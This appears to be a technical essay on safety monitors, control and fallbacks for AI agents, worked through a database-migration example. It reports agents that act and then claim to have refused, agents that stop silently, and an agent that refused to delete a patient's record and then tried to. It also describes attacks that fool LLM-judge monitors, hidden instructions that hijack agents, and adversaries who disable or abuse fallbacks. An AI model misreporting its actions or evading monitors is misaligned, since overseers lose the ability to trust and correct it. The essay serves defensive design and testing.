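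Such records also go out of date. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days of major disruption across four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A designer who fitted a distribution to the earlier quarter would have badly underestimated how often outages occurred a year later.

There is even less evidence about losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) assumes the cost of each kind of failure because insurers have no claim histories for AI agents. The cyber insurer Resilience reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) that it found no AI-specific losses among its claims for the first half of 2026. If losses are heavy-tailed, most half-years should be quiet, so one quiet half-year provides little evidence of a limit on the size of the first large loss.

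The nearest available index comes from another field. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) cites measurements that suggest an index of 1.5 to 3 for delays on mobile networks. If rollback delays fell in the same range, the monitor could approve seven steps or none, depending on the index. A designer can calculate the margin for several plausible indices. If the decision changes with the index, the margin is too uncertain to be the only support for the safety case.

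### Capping the exposure

When no practical margin makes a failure rare enough, the designer can use an exposure cap to limit the harm a failure does. The cap limits what an agent can affect before someone checks the result. For example, it might set a maximum payment or number of records, or restrict the agent to a group of customers.

The company could divide its customers into twenty equal groups and migrate one group per night. If each night carries the same risk as before, the company should expect twenty times as many late rollbacks, each affecting a twentieth of the customers, so the expected number of affected customers stays the same. But no single night can affect more than 5% of them, and after the first late rollback the company can stop and find out what went wrong. This cap is worthwhile if one very large failure is worse than twenty small ones, for example when the large one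 could close the business.

A cap can also limit how long the harm lasts. Opening the read-only copy of the old database when the window closes does this, if the copy doesn't depend on whatever delayed the rollback.

With money, a cap can make an otherwise infinite expected loss finite. Suppose each mistake costs more than x dollars with probability 1,000/x, for any x of at least 1,000. The tail index is 1 and the expected loss is infinite. With a cap of C dollars per mistake, it becomes

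1,000 × (1 + ln(C/1,000)),

or about $5,600 for a cap of $100,000. Raising the cap to $1 million raises the expected loss only to about $7,900, but makes the worst case ten times as bad. A designer who compared only the expected losses would see little reason to keep the lower cap.

A cap on payments can be set without estimating the tail, and Ray proved that plain blocking can enforce this kind of rule. Narrow permissions work similarly. At PocketOS, an access token limited to a single test database would have protected the production data however badly the agent behaved.

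An insurance limit is different because it caps what the insurer pays and leaves the rest of the loss with the customer. Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between pricing a loss and preventing it. Accurate premiums alone would only move the loss to someone else. Using 1,000 recorded software-engineering runs with assumed costs, they found that reviewing or isolating risky actions before execution cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

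Even when each agent's losses are capped, the combined loss can be large. If a hundred agents may each lose $10,000, a shared fault can cost $1 million in one morning. It can also make all of them ask for human help at once. Shared faults are plausible because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Chu and colleagues found that when one Anthropic service had an outage, each of the others usually had one on the same day, but they found no such link between providers. The company therefore needs a cap on the combined exposure of all agents that share a model or a provider, and a fallback that can run without that provider.

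## Protecting the fallback against an adversary

A safety margin calculated from logs protects against delays that happen by chance, but an adversary can cause long delays deliberately. When rollback delays in the database migration average 2 minutes, a rollback from seven steps finishes late about once in 245 attempts. An adversary who can add 12 minutes to the rollback can make it finish late whenever they choose. Until that happens, the logs look normal, so collecting more data would not reveal the problem. Assuming a heavier-tailed distribution doesn't help either, because the tail index only describes how often large delays occurred when nobody was causing them.

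The approval rule for bounded disturbances still works against an adversary because it doesn't use probabilities. It requires the fallback to work after every disturbance in the set W, no matter who or what chooses it. But the designer can no longer base W on the slowest rollback on record, because W has to include everything an adversary could do with the access they might plausibly get.

### Who moves first

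Control theorists treat this problem as a zero-sum game between a controller that tries to avoid failure and a disturbance that tries to cause it. In *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the controller moves first at each step. The disturbance's response can depend on the controller's moves up to and including the current one, but not on future moves. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) calls this an "instantaneous informational advantage" for the disturbance and notes that it makes the resulting notion of safety conservative.

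Let Vₖ(x) be 1 if the controller can avoid failure for k more steps from state x, and 0 if it can't. V₀ is 1 in every state that isn't a failure, and a failed state always has the value 0. For the other states,

Vₖ(x) = max over actions a of ( min over disturbances w in W of Vₖ₋₁(f(x, a, w)) ).

The minimum is on the inside because the disturbance chooses last.

In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), the disturbance player acts after the controller at each moment. It picks its strategy before the controller picks any inputs, but that strategy is a rule for replying to those inputs as they arrive. The safe and unsafe starting states are complementary, so from each state exactly one player can guarantee a win.

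The order in which an oversight system and an adversary act can decide whether a fallback works. Suppose the system has two backups but time to restore only one, and the adversary can spoil one of them. If the adversary acts after seeing which backup the system has picked, the restore always fails. If the system can test both backups after the adversary has acted, the restore always succeeds. If neither sees the other's choice and the system picks at random, the restore succeeds half the time. Testing the backups just before the restore is therefore more useful than testing them the week before. If the system has time to try both backups, the order doesn't matter.

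The table for the cart on a slippery floor already solves a game of this kind, because it marks a state as safe only if a single action works against every possible slide. The same eight states therefore stay safe even if an adversary controls the slide, as long as the adversary can't make the cart slide more than one cell.

### Delaying the rollback or destroying the backup

In the migration, 60 − 7k minutes are to spare after k steps. If an adversary can delay the rollback by at most d minutes in total, the monitor needs

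60 − 7k ≥ d.

The adversary costs a margin of d minutes, just as an accidental delay of the same maximum length would.

Research on denial-of-service attacks, which interrupt the connection between a controller and its machine, assumes similar limits on the adversary. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2016) restricts only how often interruptions occur and how long they last, then calculates how much interruption a system can take before it becomes unstable. *Data-Driven Resilient Predictive Control under Denial-of-Service* (2021) proves recursive feasibility for a predictive controller under such a limit, provided that the first planning problem has a solution and measurement noise is small enough.

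If the limit is on the share of time lost rather than a fixed delay, the adversary can delay long rollbacks more, because they give it more time to interrupt. If interruptions can take up at most a share q of the rollback's running time, a rollback that needs 3k minutes may take up to 3k/(1 − q). The monitor can approve seven migration steps if q is a quarter, six if it is a half and three if it is three quarters.

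Now suppose the rollback depends on a single saved copy of the old data, and the adversary can corrupt that copy. The rollback then never finishes, so no margin is large enough and the monitor should refuse even the first step. If there is a second copy that the adversary can't reach, the attack only delays the rollback. If the system needs 6 minutes to notice that the first copy is bad and switch to the second, the rollback takes 6 minutes longer and the monitor can still approve seven steps.

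### Attacks on what the monitor sees

An adversary may try to get a harmful action past the monitor instead of attacking the fallback. Ray analyses this for monitors that rely on a judge, usually a language model, to score how risky each action looks. The monitor blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. To keep the chance of harm in a task of H actions to at most δ, the designer uses known violations to set a threshold at which the judge misses at most δ/H of them on average. The chances of a miss over the whole task then add up to at most δ.

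The adversary in Ray's theorem knows the scoring method and the threshold. They can alter what the judge sees, within a fixed budget, but not the action or its effects. Let η be the most that such alterations can raise the judge's miss rate at any threshold. Each action then has a miss rate of at most δ/H + η, and adding these up over H actions gives

risk of harm ≤ δ + H × η.

With 20 actions and a δ of 5%, an adversary who can raise the miss rate by one percentage point raises this limit from 5% to 25%. A five-point increase in the miss rate raises the limit above 100%, which makes the guarantee meaningless.

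The designer can restore the 5% limit with a stricter threshold that misses at most δ/H − η of violations. This requires proof that η is below δ/H, which is only 0.25 percentage points here. Even with proof that η is at most 0.1 points, Ray's calibration method needs at least 666 known violations to find any threshold that doesn't block everything, compared with 399 without an adversary.

Ray's experiment suggests that existing judges are far from this standard. Ray rewrote the text that the judges saw for 35 violations, leaving the underlying tasks unchanged. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For the other three, the change could have been due to chance. Since Ray tested a single rewrite chosen in advance, an adversary might cause more misses. The experiment can show that a judge is weak, but it can't establish the upper limit on η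 that the theorem needs.

If an adversary can give violations the same scores as harmless actions, the only threshold that catches every violation is one that blocks everything. Blocking everything may be tolerable for an agent that drafts emails, but not for one halfway through a migration. The check that preserves the fallback should therefore not depend on a judge if there is an alternative. In the migration, the check is a calculation from the current time and the number of completed steps. Persuasive text can't change the result, though it can be wrong if either input is wrong.

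### A hostile agent and a hostile environment

Baheri and Wei's certificate holds even for a hostile agent because it covers the worst case over all controllers. It also holds when an outsider hijacks the agent through instructions hidden in a file, since those instructions change only which calls the agent proposes.

Baheri and Wei explicitly exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. Their assumptions also fail if a hostile service behaves well while the company collects its logs and badly afterwards.

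After 1,000 successful rehearsals of a restore, the certificate still allows a 5.8% chance of failure. That margin accounts for sampling error but not for an adversary who controls the backup service, who can let every rehearsal succeed and then make the real restore fail.

A designer can fix this by deciding in advance which calls have results that an adversary could influence. For those calls, the calculation should ignore the logs, as it already does for calls with too few records, and assume the worst outcome on the designer's list. If that outcome is harmful, the filter will normally have to forbid the call. The designer can avoid forbidding it by adding a second way to recover that the same adversary can't influence, so that a failed restore is no longer harmful in itself.

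The same repair should apply to HALT wherever an adversary could interfere with it.

### Adversaries who want the system to stop

Some adversaries want a harmless action blocked, or the whole system halted, because stopping it can cause the damage they want. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured both attacks that get harmful payments approved and attacks that get harmless ones blocked. Twelve monitors checked the proposed payments. Each combined one of four small language models with one of three records: the invoice, the company's vendor record or the vendor's own portal.

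Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved used one record and fooled only the monitors that read it. Attacks that blocked correct payments affected more monitors because they used a note that all twelve could see. Zanolini also tested three leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which ignored such notes in all but one case.

Zanolini's solution is to count records instead of votes. A payment goes through if the monitors that approve it read at least two different records between them. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule, and it stopped fraud equally well.

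But no rule for combining the monitors' answers can handle every pair of attacks. Suppose one attack makes all the monitors except those reading the invoice reject a correct payment, and another uses a forged invoice to make only those monitors approve a fraudulent one. The approvals look the same in both cases, so the rule must either block the correct payment or allow the fraudulent one. One attack in the study did produce this pattern, with approval only from the monitors that read a single record. Adding a simple program that compares the payment with the vendor record resolved the conflict for the attacks Zanolini measured. Persuasive notes can't fool this program, although a forged vendor record still can.

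Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a monitoring system called RiskGate whose automatic controller can only tighten. At any time, the controller may choose from

{any thresholds no higher than the current ones} ∪ {STOP}.

Lower thresholds make RiskGate block more. The controller can never raise a threshold, so an adversary can't manipulate it into gradually loosening its limits. STOP hands the system to a person.

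Marín and Chaudhary prove that this controller always has a permitted action and can always keep the system within a set of acceptable states. It always has a permitted action because STOP is always permitted. It can keep the system within the acceptable set because they define that set to include every state that follows a STOP, so the controller can choose STOP whenever the system is about to leave its normal safe region.

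The theorem, like Baheri and Wei's assumption about HALT, would therefore count stopping after the ninth step of the migration as a success. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak" and don't claim that the system can avoid STOP. Avoiding it would require tightening to take effect faster than the agent's behaviour deteriorates, which they leave as a hypothesis. To prove that the system stays safe, they would have to replace STOP with a specific fallback and show that the system always remains in its recoverable set.

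False alarms, whether accidental or deliberate, also add up in a system that can only tighten its thresholds. Suppose each alarm lowers a threshold by 10%, and the lowest permitted value is half the original. The seventh alarm would take the threshold below that value, and the controller may then have to stop the system. Whether the alarms come in one hour or over several months makes little difference, unless a person or RiskGate's separate, slower learning process raises the threshold in between.

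Marín and Chaudhary defend the one-way rule by arguing that excessive restriction is "costly but reversible", whereas the harm from too little restriction is irreversible. This is reasonable for most payments, but after seven steps of the migration, a mistaken block of more than 11 minutes leaves too little time for the rollback. Marín and Chaudhary report no measurements of RiskGate's performance and leave a game-theoretic analysis of an attacker facing it to future work.

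### Failing open and failing closed

When a monitor breaks down, it fails open if the agent's actions go through unchecked and fails closed if the system refuses them all. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for checking tool calls, fails closed by refusing every call until its checking model is available again. Monitors can also be overloaded. In tests of *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the slowest 1% of checks exceeded the 100-millisecond target at 30 requests a second.

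Past breakdowns are a poor basis for choosing between the two, because an adversary who can disable the monitor also decides when it fails. The designer should instead compare the harm an adversary could do in each case.

| Agent | If the monitor fails open | If the monitor fails closed | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a company's bills | Unchecked payments go out | Bills wait | Fail closed and call a person |
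| Passes emergency calls to ambulance crews | Some calls may reach the wrong crew | No calls reach any crew | Fail open until a human dispatcher takes over |
| Migrates a database, seven steps done | The agent may continue until a rollback no longer fits | The database stays half-converted | Refuse the agent's actions and start the rollback |

In the migration, failing closed can also block the fallback. If the rollback's commands go through the same gateway as the agent's, blocking all commands there will block the rollback. The system has to fail closed for the agent while leaving the fallback a separate route to the database.

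If the fallback starts automatically, an adversary can trigger it on purpose. If someone disabled the monitor every night, the company would keep its data but never finish the migration. Before choosing an automatic fallback, the designer should work out how much harm an adversary could do by triggering it at every opportunity. After an unexplained rollback, a person should find out why the monitor failed before the agent tries again.

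### Giving the fallback its own resources

According to *Physical AI*, a safety filter needs fresh estimates of the system's state, corrective actions that are still possible, and a fallback for when its own calculation fails. If the fallback gets any of these through the agent, an attack on the agent can disable the fallback too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in systems that predict the results of their actions. Components that share data and learned representations can fail together, and an evaluator provides useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

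For the migration, the separation could look like this:

| What the fallback needs | Risky arrangement | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The rollback reads the step count from the agent's log | It inspects the database tables directly |
| Credentials | It uses the agent's account | It has an account that the agent can neither use nor revoke |
| Computing budget | It waits in the same queue as the agent's jobs | It has a reserved machine and disk space |
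| Backups | The agent's account can delete them | A separate account holds a copy that nobody can delete until the migration is over |
| Trigger | The monitor must send a command to start it | It starts unless the monitor keeps confirming that all is well |

Adding backups does not by itself protect the fallback against an adversary. Two backups that fail independently, each 1% of the time, fail together one time in 10,000. But if the same password gives access to both, an adversary who steals it can destroy both at once. A designer should therefore count how many separate kinds of access an adversary would need to destroy every backup, instead of multiplying failure rates.

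The trigger in the last row works like a timer that the monitor has to keep resetting. The monitor should reset it only after completing a check, because a program can still be running when its checks have stopped. This would also catch a stage that hangs without reporting an error, one of the gaps that Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge in RiskGate. The reset signal needs its own credentials too, or someone who took over the agent could keep resetting the timer after the monitor had failed.

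The timer uses up some of the margin. Suppose an adversary can delay the rollback by 5 minutes, and the timer starts the rollback after 2 minutes without a signal. The monitor then needs 7 minutes to spare, and it still has 11 after seven steps. If the timer waited 7 minutes, the monitor would need 12 and could approve only six steps. But a very short timer would cause needless rollbacks whenever the network was briefly slow.

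The fallback also needs protection, because an account that can restore an old database can erase everything entered since. The account should be able to run only one fixed procedure, using a backup chosen before the migration began, and should accept no free-text instructions. An adversary who obtains the start signal can then force a rollback but can't choose what it restores.

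## Testing the fallback and checking a claimed guarantee

A fallback with its own account, machine and backup can still fail the first time anyone needs it because of an ordinary bug. Amazon has had enough trouble of this kind that it almost never uses fallbacks in its online services. The engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He uses "fallback" to mean a second way of getting the same result when the first fails.

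Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show up-to-date shipping speeds. The database couldn't answer every request, so each web server kept recent answers in a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped too because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

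Gabrielson argues that a bug can stay hidden for years in code that rarely runs. By the time the code does run, its engineers have probably forgotten how it works, and other things are already going wrong. He would usually rather spend the effort making the main system more reliable.

That advice suits a web shop better than an oversight system, where the main system is the agent. However reliable the agent becomes, the monitor still needs a fallback when it refuses an action halfway through a migration. If a service can't do without a fallback, Gabrielson recommends running it in production as often as possible. The company could restore its latest backup to a spare machine every night, and occasionally end a real maintenance window with a deliberate rollback. The rollback loses a night's work, but it tests things that a spare machine leaves out, such as the live credentials and the real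 network.

### A test procedure

Tests should start from the middle of a task, because a fallback that works at the beginning may fail later. The robots that resumed forbidden tasks after a midway takeover showed this. If the monitor allows seven migration steps, the middle and end of each give 14 natural starting points.

Faults that occur partway through a step need their own tests. Sah and colleagues injected faults before a change began, partway through it, and after it had finished but before the confirmation arrived. Faults before the change caused no duplicate effects. On the multi-part jobs they tested, simple retries, unique request labels and a local log of past actions all failed when the fault came partway through. A thorough test should also include faults during compensation and at another point they list, after the confirmation arrives but before the agent's software saves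 its progress.

The researchers ran each task twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, to separate failed recoveries from tasks the agent couldn't do anyway. In one task, which changed a database's structure, agents using simple retries succeeded in 48 of 80 normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 25 of those 48 cases (52.1%). No retry duplicated the change, because the database rejected a second attempt to apply it. A tester who checked only for duplicates would therefore have missed the 23 failed recoveries.

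The next step is to test the rollback with each thing it depends on broken in turn: its sensors, credentials, computing budget, backups and trigger. Testing it with nothing broken adds a sixth condition, and running all six from 14 starting points makes 84 combinations. Running every combination once at normal speed on a copy of the database takes about 16 hours of rollback time.

Some of the faults should be silent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a truncated result produces no error message, and that agents sometimes make up results even when they receive one. The tester should therefore inspect the database itself and not rely on what the agent or the rollback script reports. Faults should also vary in duration. A one-second outage of the backup server tests the retry logic, while a lasting outage tests the switch to the second copy.

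A tester can find more faults to inject by checking what the design depends on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists such dependencies for several recovery systems. Planarian, for example, reverses remote changes by replaying recorded compensating actions, which must exist and succeed, so an obvious test is to make one fail. The same paper describes a study of rollback in five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment, unauthorised mail forwarding and a bypass of a malware check. A test should therefore continue after the rollback, with the agent running again, to see whether it repeats any actions.

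To compare two safeguards, the tester can use the method from *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), which records the model's proposed actions and then replays the same ones in every trial. Differences in the results then can't come from the model proposing different actions.

The fallback also needs a test under load. At Amazon, a test that disabled one cache would have passed, because the database could easily handle requests from one extra server. Suppose two migrations share a backup server, and rolling both back at once gives each rollback half the server's speed. After seven steps, each rollback takes 42 minutes instead of 21, but only 32 minutes are left. The tester should start as many fallbacks at once as a single shared fault could trigger.

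For each run, the tester should record whether the database was intact, how long the rollback took and what data it lost. Ding and colleagues found that researchers describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work. They suggest scoring recovery against a stated objective, as database engineers do when they set limits on how long an outage may last and how much recent data may be lost. The times matter even if every run succeeds, because a rollback that finishes one minute before its deadline on a quiet test machine may well miss it on a busy one.

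### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean tests can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 84 | 3.6% |
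| 300 | 1% |
| 1,050 | 0.29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One clean pass through the 84 combinations is therefore weak evidence. To support a failure rate of 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 clean rollbacks. At one a night, that would take 82 years. Test copies would need about 234 days of machine time, or 12 days with 20 copies running at once.

Each failure raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten. For a rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 30,000 runs to about 47,000. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good overstates the confidence. If someone fixes a bug during testing, the count should normally start again, since the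 earlier runs tested different software.

Even a large number of clean runs can mislead. Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the tests must resemble real use, and that passing them must reflect something more general than the particular cases chosen. If 30,000 tests are spread evenly over 84 combinations, each combination gets about 357, and that many clean runs show only that its failure rate is below about 0.84%. If failures are concentrated where seven steps are complete and the disk is full, they will not be visible in the overall figure.

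The same applies to the 1,050 clean episodes of Baheri and Wei, which support a rate below 0.29% if one treats them as independent. Only 273 of them contained the hidden malicious instruction, so for attacked runs the limit is about 1.1%. (Their certificate doesn't rest on this count.)

Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's total counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts each. Neither number can be used directly in the formula. Thousands of rollbacks of the same database copy in one night have a similar problem, because they all share the same network conditions and any peculiarities of that copy.

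Harder tests can provide much more evidence per run. Suppose an unsafe system would fail a test 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The acceptable system is nine times as likely to pass a single run (0.9/0.1 = 9). Kaur compares this with ordinary tests in which the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 runs and the acceptable one half as often. It would take about 4,400 clean runs of those tests to provide as much evidence as that one pass. This is a good reason to run many tests after seven steps with a slow backup server. But these tests can't be used to estimate how often rollbacks fail on a typical night, because they exclude typical nights.

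### Agents that stop by themselves

An agent that notices a problem and stops before the monitor has to intervene may leave more time for the fallback. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions can encourage this. They gave 12 models 144 scenarios in which another language model simulated the tools. Of the three prompts they used, one didn't mention quitting, one allowed it, and one required it if the agent couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. A language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness.

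Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17, while the explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent that was only permitted to quit noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. An agent with the explicit instruction stopped and asked.

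The effect varied widely between models. With the explicit instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72.2% of tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 11.8%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly.

The safety score counts risks from the tool calls the agent made, but not harm from leaving a task unfinished. The instruction also tells the agent to quit when none of its possible actions is safe, which assumes that quitting is always safe. An agent that abandoned the migration after nine steps would be following this instruction, and could get a perfect safety score even though it left the database half-converted.

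*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to stop and when to carry on. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradictory record or a broken tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right.

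The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should decline. The table shows what happened when they should have declined.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
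| Acted, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

Stopping silently does no harm in most of these tasks, but in the middle of a migration it would leave the monitor with no signal to start the rollback. Stopping late can be just as bad. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem became visible only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output. The models were no more cautious with tasks that change something than with tasks that only produce a report.

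Each model attempted each task only once. Language models wrote the tasks, although human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later models may do better. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment with older models, in which an agent refused to delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it.

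An instruction to quit has almost no downside and is worth including. But if an agent quits and the task can't safely be left as it is, the oversight system should start the fallback. The system also needs a timer for agents that stop without reporting it.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to approve a safety claim can begin with four questions:

1. Does the guarantee hold from the present state, or only from the start?
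2. Is the stated risk for one step, one whole run or one use of the fallback?
3. Which agents and which disturbances does it cover?
4. What does it assume about the fallback, and has anyone tested that?

The theorem behind Baheri and Wei's certificate gives a risk limit for every state and every number of remaining calls, so a reviewer can look up the limit for the agent's current state. However, only the starting state has to meet the designer's ceiling, and a later state may have a higher risk. The certificate's main weakness is still its assumption that halting is always safe.

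The assumptions behind a certified figure deserve as much attention as the figure itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates similar certificates for tasks with many steps, warns that audits don't test these assumptions and that changing one can change the figure substantially.

A hypothetical vendor promises that its monitor keeps the risk of a half-converted database below 0.1%, whatever agent the customer uses. As evidence, it offers 3,000 test rollbacks, all of which finished before the maintenance window closed.

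| Question | What the vendor's documents show | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Present state or start? | The monitor sets the number of permitted steps once, when the window opens | After a long delay, the promise no longer holds |
| Step, run or use? | Each test was one rollback | Twenty nights with a rollback carry a combined risk of up to about 2% |
| Which agents and disturbances? | Any agent that can act only through the monitor, but only accidental delays | An adversary could still delay the rollback or destroy the backup |
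| What about the fallback? | Every test began after three steps | The tests don't cover a rollback from seven |

The last answer is the most damaging. After three steps, 48 minutes are left and the rollback needs 9, which leaves 39 to spare. After seven steps, the spare time is only 11 minutes. A rollback that ran 25 minutes late would pass the vendor's test after three steps but fail after seven on a real night.

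The reviewer should therefore ask for the recorded times. If 15 of the 3,000 rollbacks ran more than 11 minutes late, the same delays after seven steps would cause failures about 0.5% of the time, five times the promised limit. The true rate could be higher, because delays are more likely in a longer rollback.

The vendor's evidence supports a narrower claim. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 rollbacks would miss the deadline if they started on schedule after three steps and met only the kinds of delay present in the tests. To support the same claim for rollbacks that start after seven steps, the vendor would need 3,000 tests starting at that point, none missing the deadline.

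### What the EU AI Act and the Singapore Consensus require

The stopping and robustness duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as certain AI in regulated products. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, such a system's overseers must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much it requires is open to dispute.

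The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it makes fail-safe plans optional. Providers can achieve this resilience through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed both without changing their wording. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. They apply to systems already on the market by then only if the design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

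Under the amendment, these two articles also do not apply directly to machinery, which includes many robots. Instead, the Commission must update the EU's machinery rules with requirements that reflect the two articles, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a deadline for reaching one. After nine steps of the migration, no stop button can bring the database to a safe state in time. On a natural reading, the duty therefore affects the earlier steps too, because the system has to keep a safe halt possible. It is not yet clear whether regulators will read it that way.

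The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a non-binding document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further. Its companion report on AI agents includes a principle of interruptibility, under which people should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. Developers should build these controls outside the agent's reasoning. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for stopping it and, where necessary, undoing its effects. One of the report's examples is Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that a system can reverse them together.

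No agent that makes final payments can meet a literal reading of this principle. For the migration, a practical test is to press the stop button at each of the 14 starting points, then check who starts the rollback and whether the database is intact when the window closes.
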